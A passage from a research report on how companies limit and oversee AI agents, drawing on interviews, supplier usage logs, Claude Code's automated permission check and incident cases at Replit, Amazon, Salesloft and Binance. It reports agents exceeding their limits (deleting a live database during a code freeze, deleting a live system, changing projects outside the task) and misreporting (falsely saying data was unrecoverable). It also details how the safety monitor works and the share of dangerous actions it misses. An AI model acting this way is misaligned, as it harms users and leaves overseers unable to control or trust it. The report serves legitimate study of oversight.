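Interviewed teams said they put output quality and correctness ahead of security. They mostly expected design choices such as read-only access to provide security as well. Read-only access stops an agent from deleting records, but an agent that can write reports could still include confidential data in them, as in the invoice experiment on human approval.

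Many of the same systems also fit much of the staged reading. If the figures for short runs and for confidential data both held across all 86 systems, at least 37 per cent would combine short runs with confidential data. Teams also said they released agents to employees first, because errors there do less damage and an expert is close by. Their evidence was weaker, since 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions. These methods can justify giving an agent more scope, but some of the errors they uncover will already have reached users.

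### What people do when they oversee an agent

A limit of 10 steps ensures that a person gets involved, but not that the person looks carefully. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Developers at other firms hesitated to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition over agents. Competition therefore makes it harder to study what firms do, whatever effect it has on the limits they set.

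The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent run in real time, probably because they had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly.

Reviewing the result took more effort, and developers took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan. Some accepted code because it passed its tests, even when the agent had written the tests, and others skimmed. Developers tended to trust the agent when they did not know a programming language or software library, even though they were then least able to spot a mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because there is more output than anyone can read. One developer said that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

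Developers also checked agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. This resembles what the security agencies recommend, except that each developer decided alone which work was important. Engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) also restricted their agents without formal guidance from their employers. One took away an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he had not intended. Such a limit may never appear in company policy, and it can disappear when the engineer changes jobs.

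### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies suggest that the limits of 2025 largely remained, but none repeats the earlier survey, and most cover only software development. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and rated each company's most advanced everyday use of AI from 0 to 5. Seven companies were at level 1, where employees use AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents do bounded tasks such as reviewing code, and one was at level 3, where people direct several agents that share the work. None had reached level 4, where agents build complete software from a general request.

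Four of the 12 companies had gone further in experiments than in everyday use. One company in a safety-regulated industry had built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions, but it could not document limits on the agents' behavior, as its rules required. All the level 2 companies had a person verify the work. At one of these companies, agents that only reviewed code still reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours.

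*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (November 2026) describes an agent that helps a company analyse trials of new features. The paper attributes trust in the agent to approved tools, knowledge that experts have checked and a required format for results. It recommends building such constraints instead of pursuing full autonomy, much as the teams of 2025 did.

Individual developers also say they prefer narrow access. In the 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 62 per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent would never give it administrator privileges. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that 69 per cent of deployed systems retrieve sensitive data, because the developers were mostly describing assistants on their own computers, whereas a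 company may build an agent specifically to process confidential records.

Their supervision was looser than their rules. Forty per cent let agents run with little active monitoring, and 32 per cent paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. Those changes were outside the scope of its task, but its permissions allowed them.

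Wu and colleagues found in August and September 2026 that 53 per cent of developers restricted their agents' access and 63 per cent required approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 20 per cent logged or audited what agents did. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy agents had, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained about 2 per cent. If firms were giving agents autonomy in low-risk uses first, autonomy should depend heavily on the task. Even in security and compliance work, 39 per cent of developers gave agents high autonomy.

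Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards, and they were more likely to approve actions without looking closely. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, a third of the total, approved most types of action without close review more often than the others did. These results are self-reported and do not show that one habit caused another, but they suggest that some developers give agents more autonomy without adding the controls that the agencies recommend. The results do not show that oversight has weakened since 2025, because the earlier study covered a company's deployed systems and this one covered personal habits.

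### Whether the limits depend on unreliable agents

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents mainly because they could not count on them to behave correctly every time. Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes ten steps correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it has about the same chance of completing 50 steps, so a team that cared only about this risk could allow runs five times as long. Similarly, the firm in the economic model checks less when errors cost it less.

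*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers gave AI models 150 customer-service tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. In December 2025 the best model failed about 40 per cent of them. Strong models usually found the right information but missed what it implied. For example, one model did not classify a refund request as a return, although the customer had written that the package had arrived. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the short runs in deployed systems reflected "genuine capability limitations". Their results apply to the models of that time, and teams using better ones have less reason to keep the same limits.

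Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a "deliberate design principle". Most of the agents they studied assist experts, and many do work that nobody can check quickly. For example, the insurance team may learn of an error only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late. But Pan and colleagues collected their evidence while agents were unreliable, so they could not observe whether teams would keep people involved once agents became more reliable.

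Other research gives firms reasons to keep some limits even on accurate agents. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on a task modelled on banks' identity checks on customers. In 31 to 49 per cent of the runs that produced correct answers, the agent had used none of the required verification tools. A bank has to show that it made the checks, so a correct answer is not enough. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Better models alone would not meet these demands, but better logs and ways to undo actions might, and firms could then have good reasons to grant more autonomy.

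However, human review can take a lot of staff time. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an agent that helps run recommendation systems, which choose what to show each user. The agent proposes changes and an operator decides whether to make them. The paper estimates that at the scale of the Chinese technology company Tencent, this review takes 40 to 80 hours a month for each line of business, roughly a quarter to a half of one person's working time. A company with many such lines has an obvious reason to cut those hours, even if it has no competitors.

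A company that keeps human reviewers might still lose the benefit of having them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skill and attention they need to oversee it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and giving them regular practice at the work itself. Their position paper draws largely on research into other kinds of automation, so it offers little direct evidence about agents.

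None of these studies tests whether competition leads firms to loosen limits on agents. In the 2025 survey, 80 per cent of the 66 respondents who answered said they used agents to raise productivity, which a company would want with or without rivals. The researchers' interview outline had 11 topics, none of them about competitors. The interviews do suggest that competition over speed would matter most for agents that must respond in real time, as five of the 20 did. An agent that talks to customers on the phone cannot easily pause for a supervisor, so a firm that required approval could lose business to one that did not. The other 15 agents could work in the background, where a few minutes' wait for approval would matter little because the same job might take a person hours or days.

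Some teams have set conditions for relaxing their limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent that runs scientific computing jobs. It can read files and edit the user's own work without asking, but a person must approve every job it submits and any change it makes elsewhere. The developers record failures and users' corrections, and they will not remove an approval step until the records show that the agent can perform that action reliably without correction. This is the staged reading in practice. The developers are waiting for evidence about the agent and do not mention rivals.

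Approval rates are better evidence of an agent's reliability when people review its requests carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats one practitioner's rule that an agent can take over a type of action once people approve about 95 per cent of its requests unchanged, though irreversible actions always need human approval. Nobody has tested the 95 per cent threshold, and an agent would meet it if its supervisor approved every request without checking.

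## Usage records from deployed agents

Companies that supply AI agents keep logs of what the agents do. The logs cover far more work than a researcher could watch, and they don't depend on what people remember or choose to admit. Anthropic has published several studies of its own logs, but it sells the agents it studied and decides which results to release, so its figures call for the same caution as a sponsor's survey.

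### What a supplier can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of logs. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are a model's requests to use a tool, for example to read a file or send a message. The calls came from thousands of customers whose own software connects to Anthropic's Claude models through its public API. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so its researchers examined each one separately. The second set comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In those logs the researchers could follow whole sessions, but nearly all of the work was software development.

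Anthropic's logs omit some human review. If the invoice company built its agent on Claude, Anthropic could see the agent's request to enter a bill in the accounts, along with the instructions and conversation that led to it, but not a clerk checking the week's entries on Friday or a bank holding a large payment for confirmation.

Usage records can also suggest human involvement where there was none. Privacy limits kept the researchers from reading customers' calls themselves, so they had Claude classify them. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes wrongly reported that one was. A call can contain a message from someone who isn't directing the agent, as an invoice agent's calls often do. Anthropic describes its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement, but they are an upper bound only on involvement the records could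 show.

The sample also counts calls rather than companies, so a firm whose coding agent makes 1,000 calls a day would have a hundred times the weight of a firm whose invoice agent makes 10. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while finance, sales and customer service each made up a few per cent at most.

### Risk and oversight in a million tool calls

Anthropic found that 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the calls. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

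Even a rate of 0.8 per cent can matter to a busy firm, because an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions a day. The averages do not show whether a person approved those actions. Reversible actions can also be risky. Reading a supplier's bank details changes nothing in the accounts, but if the details then reach the wrong person, the company can't take them back.

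Claude also gave each call a risk score and an autonomy score from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant a failure would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it was working independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Most actions had low risk scores, while autonomy scores varied more widely.

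| What the agents did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hid code for stealing access keys in ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Released bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitored the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |

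The researchers gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score, and they advise using the scores only to compare actions. Cryptocurrency trading, for example, scored 2.2 out of 10, though few auditors would accept unsupervised trading as a low-risk task. Anthropic's finding that most actions are low-risk therefore does not mean that most would be low-risk under the security agencies' advice.

Some of the alarming entries may be harmless. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Anthropic also left out groups of calls that came from too few customers, so an unusual and dangerous use at a single firm would not appear.

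A person appeared to take part in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). Anthropic suggests that people can't practically approve every step of a long job, and that complex jobs may come from experienced users who give agents more independence. A simple task, such as making a payment, can still be risky, and the 87 per cent figure does not show that people supervise payments closely.

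### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of them, while users who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. The rise was gradual, which fits trust growing slowly. But Claude Code required approval by default at that time, so some users may have just taken a while to change a setting they never liked.

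The experienced users were probably not typical. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that often see more prompts than most users and are probably better at directing it. Someone who uses an invoice agent twice a week might never turn on auto-approve.

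Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. However, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions are therefore a poor measure of how often people stop something dangerous. They may also come too late, since stopping an agent does not recall an email it has sent.

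The technology news site The Decoder gives the change less weight, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but even experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption.

The longest periods that agents worked alone also grew. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median hardly changed from about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the only reason. It fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, perhaps because new users were more cautious or brought different work.

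Anthropic's staff also gave the agent more freedom as it improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits the idea that people supervise agents less as they become more reliable, but Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well, and Claude again judged whether the tasks succeeded.

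Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI have made similar arguments. All three companies would profit if customers believed this. The claim could still be true, but a long successful coding session is weak evidence that an agent can safely handle payments.

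### The work that people and businesses hand over

The logs contain some evidence that agents are doing a wider range of work, as well as acting more autonomously. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share devoted mainly to operating software (including releasing, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Writing and data analysis together grew from about 10 to 20 per cent, and fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent.

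Operating software often means changing live systems, where mistakes can immediately affect customers. A rise in its share may therefore mean more high-stakes work. But the number and mix of users changed over the same months, so the share could have risen without any firm giving its agent a new kind of task.

On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction led to an average of about 10 actions by the agent, close to the step limits many teams reported for their own agents. The average rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. These figures exclude sessions that run without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says such sessions are a substantial share of use, and they are presumably the least supervised.

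Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and businesses use Claude, covers a wider range of work. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business uses through the API showed automation, compared with about 50 per cent on its chat service, Claude.ai. Automation here means that a person hands over a task with little back-and-forth. A request to translate a document counts even if the model can only return a translation, so automation in this sense is not the same as autonomy in a risky setting.

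Anthropic (2026) found that automation still dominated API use in November 2025. Office and administrative work made up 13 per cent of API traffic, up three percentage points from August. This work includes managing email, processing documents and updating customer records, so the category probably covers agents much like the one in the invoice example.

In the next report, which used data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the automated share of API use had fallen sharply. A change in the mix of products could have lowered the measured share even if no firm had taken tasks back. Claude Code had grown to a large share of API traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small calls that the classifier labels separately.

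Two more sensitive uses each at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February: business sales and outreach, which includes writing emails to potential customers, and automated trading and market monitoring, which includes proposing investments. The data does not show whether a person approved the emails or trades, but a firm's rivals might well gain from moving faster in these activities.

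In Claude.ai, unlike in Claude Code, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task and more likely to work on it with Claude. Growing trust does not always lead people to delegate more, and its effect seems to depend on the product.

A later Economic Index report compared Claude's autonomy across Anthropic's products, using a model to rate it from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating the same kinds of task more fully. For example, a typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but one instruction in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when both sides of the comparison used a Sonnet model. A supplier may therefore be able to raise autonomy by changing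 its product, even if the AI model stays the same and no customer decides to take more risk.

### From approval prompts to an automated check

Anthropic made such a change to Claude Code in 2026. In March, it reported that users approved 93 per cent of the prompts asking them to allow an action, and in August it reported 97 per cent. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved refusal.

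A high approval rate can result from careful review as well as from approving without looking. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic contrasts the 97 per cent approval rate with users' rejection of 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans. Users do push back when they care about the answer, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rejection rate is also weak evidence of how well they spot danger. The stronger evidence is the experiment in which Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

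Many users had also given their agents more autonomy before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had created standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

According to Anthropic, the automated check in auto mode doesn't review reading files or editing them within the project. For riskier actions, such as running commands, a second AI model quickly decides whether to allow or block the action. If it decides to block, it reasons more carefully before making a final decision. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a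 session, the agent goes back to asking a person.

In tests that Anthropic published in March, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real agent actions that were dangerous and went beyond the user's request. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly permit an agent to overwrite the work's history.

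The default changed in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Customers on Team plans can choose the automated check, with a person's approval still the default |
| 14 August | The check becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on plans for individuals and smaller teams |
| Late September | A new version extends the default to terminal and code-editor sessions on other plans, with some exceptions |
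| End of October | The check becomes the default in most Claude apps on plans for individuals and smaller teams |
| 4 November | A guide for building agents on Anthropic's platform starts giving new agents the check by default |

In March, administrators had to approve Claude Code's new auto mode before their staff could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said the mode would soon reach Enterprise and API customers too and explained how administrators could disable it. In August, Anthropic kept the mode optional for these customers to give administrators time to review it, but planned to make it their default within about a month.

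The automated check seems to have become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's official documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, stated in early December that newer versions start terminal and code-editor sessions with the check, and that only older versions restrict this default to particular plans. The engineer Aleinikov (2026) had already described the change on 28 September in *Claude Code Modes Compared*.

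Anthropic's update of 22 October complicates this account. Anthropic said that Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the check became the default for their organisations, which suggests the change was still to come. But the update covered most Claude apps, so Anthropic may have meant those outside Claude Code. Anthropic had also explained in September that administrators could set a starting mode for all staff or remove the automated check entirely. The new default therefore does not show what each enterprise now does, but a firm that never looked at its settings may have stopped requiring human approval without deciding to.

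### Looser limits or a better check

The software writer Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, tells teams that their "safety posture quietly loosened" when they updated. The warning is fair for teams that had read each prompt carefully. Anthropic wrote in March that replacing careful manual approval with the check was "arguably a regression", and it still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems. But "quietly" doesn't fairly describe the August change, which Anthropic announced a week ahead.

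Auto mode could be a stricter default for a team that clicked through the prompts or had turned them off. It ignores standing rules broad enough to let an agent run almost any code. People who had never changed their settings moved to auto mode, but those who had already chosen another default could keep it. Anyone who had turned off all checks may therefore have continued without them.

Anthropic's main evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Anthropic had a model grade these sessions for harm. In 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting records from a live database. The figure was 2.4 per cent with auto mode, which also had a lower rate at every other level of harm that Anthropic tested.

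The comparison leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged, so it doesn't show that auto mode caused less harm overall. Suppose 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions were flagged, out of equal totals. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto-mode sessions would have involved serious harm. Auto mode would have more seriously harmful sessions if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. That could happen if longer runs gave the safety systems more to flag, or if they flagged attempts that the check had already blocked.

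Users also chose their own mode in those months. Anthropic describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who uses auto mode for most work but approves actions individually when the agent touches live systems. If many people did this, manual sessions would contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well people reviewed the agent's actions. The sample included only accounts that let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, which may have excluded many firms with confidential work. Assigning the two modes at random could have avoided some of these problems.

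The reported gain in output has a similar weakness. Anthropic says that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Productive developers may be more likely to adopt auto mode, in which case some of the difference would have existed anyway. Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether it adjusted for this. Developers can also split one change into several pull requests, so a higher count does not always mean more useful work. If the same people review 25 per cent more pull requests in the same total time, they have 20 per cent less time for each.

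A firm would want such a gain even without rivals, and customers mainly cite convenience. Anthropic reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had started building a similar check before auto mode existed. The check approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent the rest to a person. Nuro's engineers disliked answering prompts, but the company thought turning them off was too dangerous. Gusto wanted to keep engineers who were tired of prompts from bypassing checks altogether. Neither company mentions a competitor, but Anthropic chose these customers and wrote up their stories, and a firm might not advertise that it had relaxed its limits to keep up with rivals.

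These customers kept some limits. Engineers at Nuro block the most destructive commands. At Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, a manager set his own agent not to message other people without approval. But Garner's agent also connects to systems for customer relations, support and data storage. If those systems contain sensitive data, the company is going against the security agencies' advice, read strictly, whatever its approval rules.

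Later changes to Claude Code tightened some limits on the agent and loosened another. According to its changelog, Anthropic (2026) added an option in October to stop the agent's file-editing tools from changing anything outside its assigned folders. In early November, the agent began asking before it sent a user's account email address to the network. A few days later, Anthropic raised from 10 to 20 the number of messages a desktop session could send to the user's other sessions before waiting for the user to type. The first two changes suggest that speed was not Anthropic's only concern.

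Anthropic's decision is easier to defend as a way to replace a weak check than as proof that the new check is good enough. The company has fairly strong evidence that people miss most dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about harm in real use. Competition may still have influenced when it made the change and how it presented it. The August announcement promotes longer autonomous runs and higher output, and it compares auto mode's safety with a rival product's.

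### Other suppliers

The rival product is OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has its own automated review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both agents against hidden malicious instructions. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83 per cent) succeeded against OpenAI's model with automated review. OpenAI had released a newer version of its review before Anthropic published the results, so the difference may have changed.

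The test is weak evidence that Anthropic's check works, because on average only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against its newest models with the check off. OpenAI's review seems to have made more difference, since 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded without it. A separate exercise by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

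Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has also made automated review the default, but only for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a small AI model that can inspect files before allowing or blocking an action. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode. Some enterprise customers had previously seen about 40 per cent of actions blocked.

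Gomes and McPeak give the same two reasons as Anthropic, that agents are more productive with fewer interruptions and that people stop reading repeated prompts. They do not report how many dangerous actions the review misses. A low rate of interruptions is convenient for users, but a review that missed many dangerous actions could also have a low rate.

Anthropic's and Cursor's defaults may be similar because the suppliers copied each other to avoid losing customers, or because each found that its users ignored prompts. Competition between suppliers can improve safety where customers can compare test results, such as those in Anthropic's comparison with Codex. Companies that use the agents may face less pressure to be safe than suppliers do, because their own customers can't see their approval settings.

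There is less usage data from outside coding. Anthropic cites a 2025 analysis by Yang and colleagues, which found that productivity and learning tasks dominated in data from Perplexity, an AI search company. The type of task does not show what permissions an agent had or who checked its work. Official counts of businesses that use AI have the same limitation unless they separate agents from chatbots and record what the agents may do without approval.

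## Incident reports and breach post-mortems

Incident reports can show what an agent was able to reach, which safeguard was missing and who bore the loss. Suppliers' logs rarely show the harm a mistake caused, though they cover millions of ordinary actions and incident reports cover very few. In four cases between July 2025 and October 2026, the companies involved or their investigators explained at least part of what went wrong. At Replit and Amazon, agents damaged systems they were working on. At Salesloft and Binance, attackers exploited an AI tool or the access that came with it.

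### A deleted database at Replit

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build a web application with a database of business executives' contact details. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, reproduces part of an article based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. According to the article, Lemkin had built everything on Replit and worked with the agent for nine days.

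Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a ban on changes, but the agent deleted the live database. The *SaaStr* page (named after Lemkin's company) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, describes the commands as unauthorised. The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent. A language model usually follows such an instruction, but nothing forces it to. If Replit had kept the live database out of the agent's reach during development, the agent could have ignored the freeze without destroying any real data. Masad wrote that this kind of deletion "should never be possible".

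The harm was smaller than it first seemed. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback could not restore the data, but that he then recovered it manually. The article in the Alicante post credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

The agent also produced several explanations of its behaviour. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it "panicked instead of thinking" and rating the damage at 95 out of 100. These statements are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible confession whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

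According to Masad, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The Stack quotes him as saying that staff had worked over the weekend to start releasing changes. If Replit could add the separation that quickly, cost was probably not the main reason it hadn't done so earlier. Replit might have thought that a second database would confuse beginners, or might not have foreseen the problem.

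### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a problem in a live system. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that a 13-hour interruption followed. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the agent had decided to delete the system and rebuild it.

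The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* also described how the agent got that power. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. They said the engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but did not need it in this incident or in another involving an AI tool. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

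Amazon publicly disputed the report. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual work. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if that incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, but they don't make clear what it was.

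GeekWire presents the dispute as part of a wider question about who or what is responsible when an agent causes damage. But the two sides largely agree on the facts most relevant to the security agencies' advice. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the agent could use them. The agencies warn against this kind of access, which least privilege would have prevented.

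Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but one of the newspaper's sources said the engineers let the agent work "without intervention". Someone may have changed the default or approved the deletion without understanding it, but the published statements don't show which.

Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but an engineer with too much access might go years without using it, because few people would try to repair a live system by deleting it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, it would have to compare damaging errors per change for agents and for people, and its reply does not include that comparison.

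Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This suggests that it saw the lack of a second reviewer as part of the problem, even though it blamed the outage on permissions.

### Stolen keys at Salesloft

Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to those companies' other systems, such as their Salesforce databases or email, to look up or record customer details. These connections use OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program access another without a password each time.

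In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesloft's customers. CyberScoop reported that the attackers had first got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company stores code, and kept access for months, until June. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who investigated for Google and its security company Mandiant, at first linked the thefts only to Salesforce. Two days later they advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. The attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to The Record, Larsen knew of at least 700 victims.

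No AI model is known to have made a mistake in this case. The attackers did not have to trick the chat agent, because they had the access tokens it used. Requiring a person to approve each of Drift's actions would have made no difference, since the attackers were not acting through Drift. Tokens that gave less access or expired sooner could have reduced the harm.

The case also shows that judging an agent's risk only by its task can be misleading. The agent's credentials gave access to records unrelated to visitors' questions, even though answering questions on a website looks like low-risk work and many of Salesloft's customers may have classed it that way.

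Salesloft took Drift offline, isolated it from other systems and replaced the stolen credentials. Mandiant confirmed that Drift's systems were separate from Salesloft's main ones, and Salesloft then restored its connection to Salesforce. However, Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft did not explain how the attackers got into its GitHub account. Customers therefore learned how the tokens were stolen from Drift, but not what mistake let the attackers in.

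### The theft from Binance

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The next day, the company said in its *Security Incident Update* that an attacker might have used an engineer's laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals. It published a fuller report on 3 November, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

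The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that someone had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency. In September they posed as an employer and persuaded a second engineer to open a coding test containing malicious software. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer "together with an internal AI tool" to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start the withdrawals.

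Constantin does not explain what the AI tool was for, what it had permission to do or how the attackers used it, so it is unclear whether the tool breached least privilege. It clearly did if it could run commands on colleagues' computers, but a tool that only answered questions about the company's systems might have had quite ordinary permissions and still helped an intruder find a way in.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, regards the tool as the only new element of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the others, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission", and adds that "none of it required a model". If so, the attackers might have reached the wallets without the tool, perhaps more slowly. It would be wrong to count the whole $6.3 billion as a loss caused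 by careless use of AI.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the hack on vibe coding, the practice of having an AI write software from a description. This explanation is too simple because the attack took five months and depended on a false job offer and stolen credentials.

Binance promised to cover every customer's loss. By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, so Binance will be about $3.45 billion short even if it recovers all of that. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the company rebuilt systems and retired credentials linked to the affected engineers.

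### Why the access was there

The four cases differ in which of the recommended restrictions would have helped.

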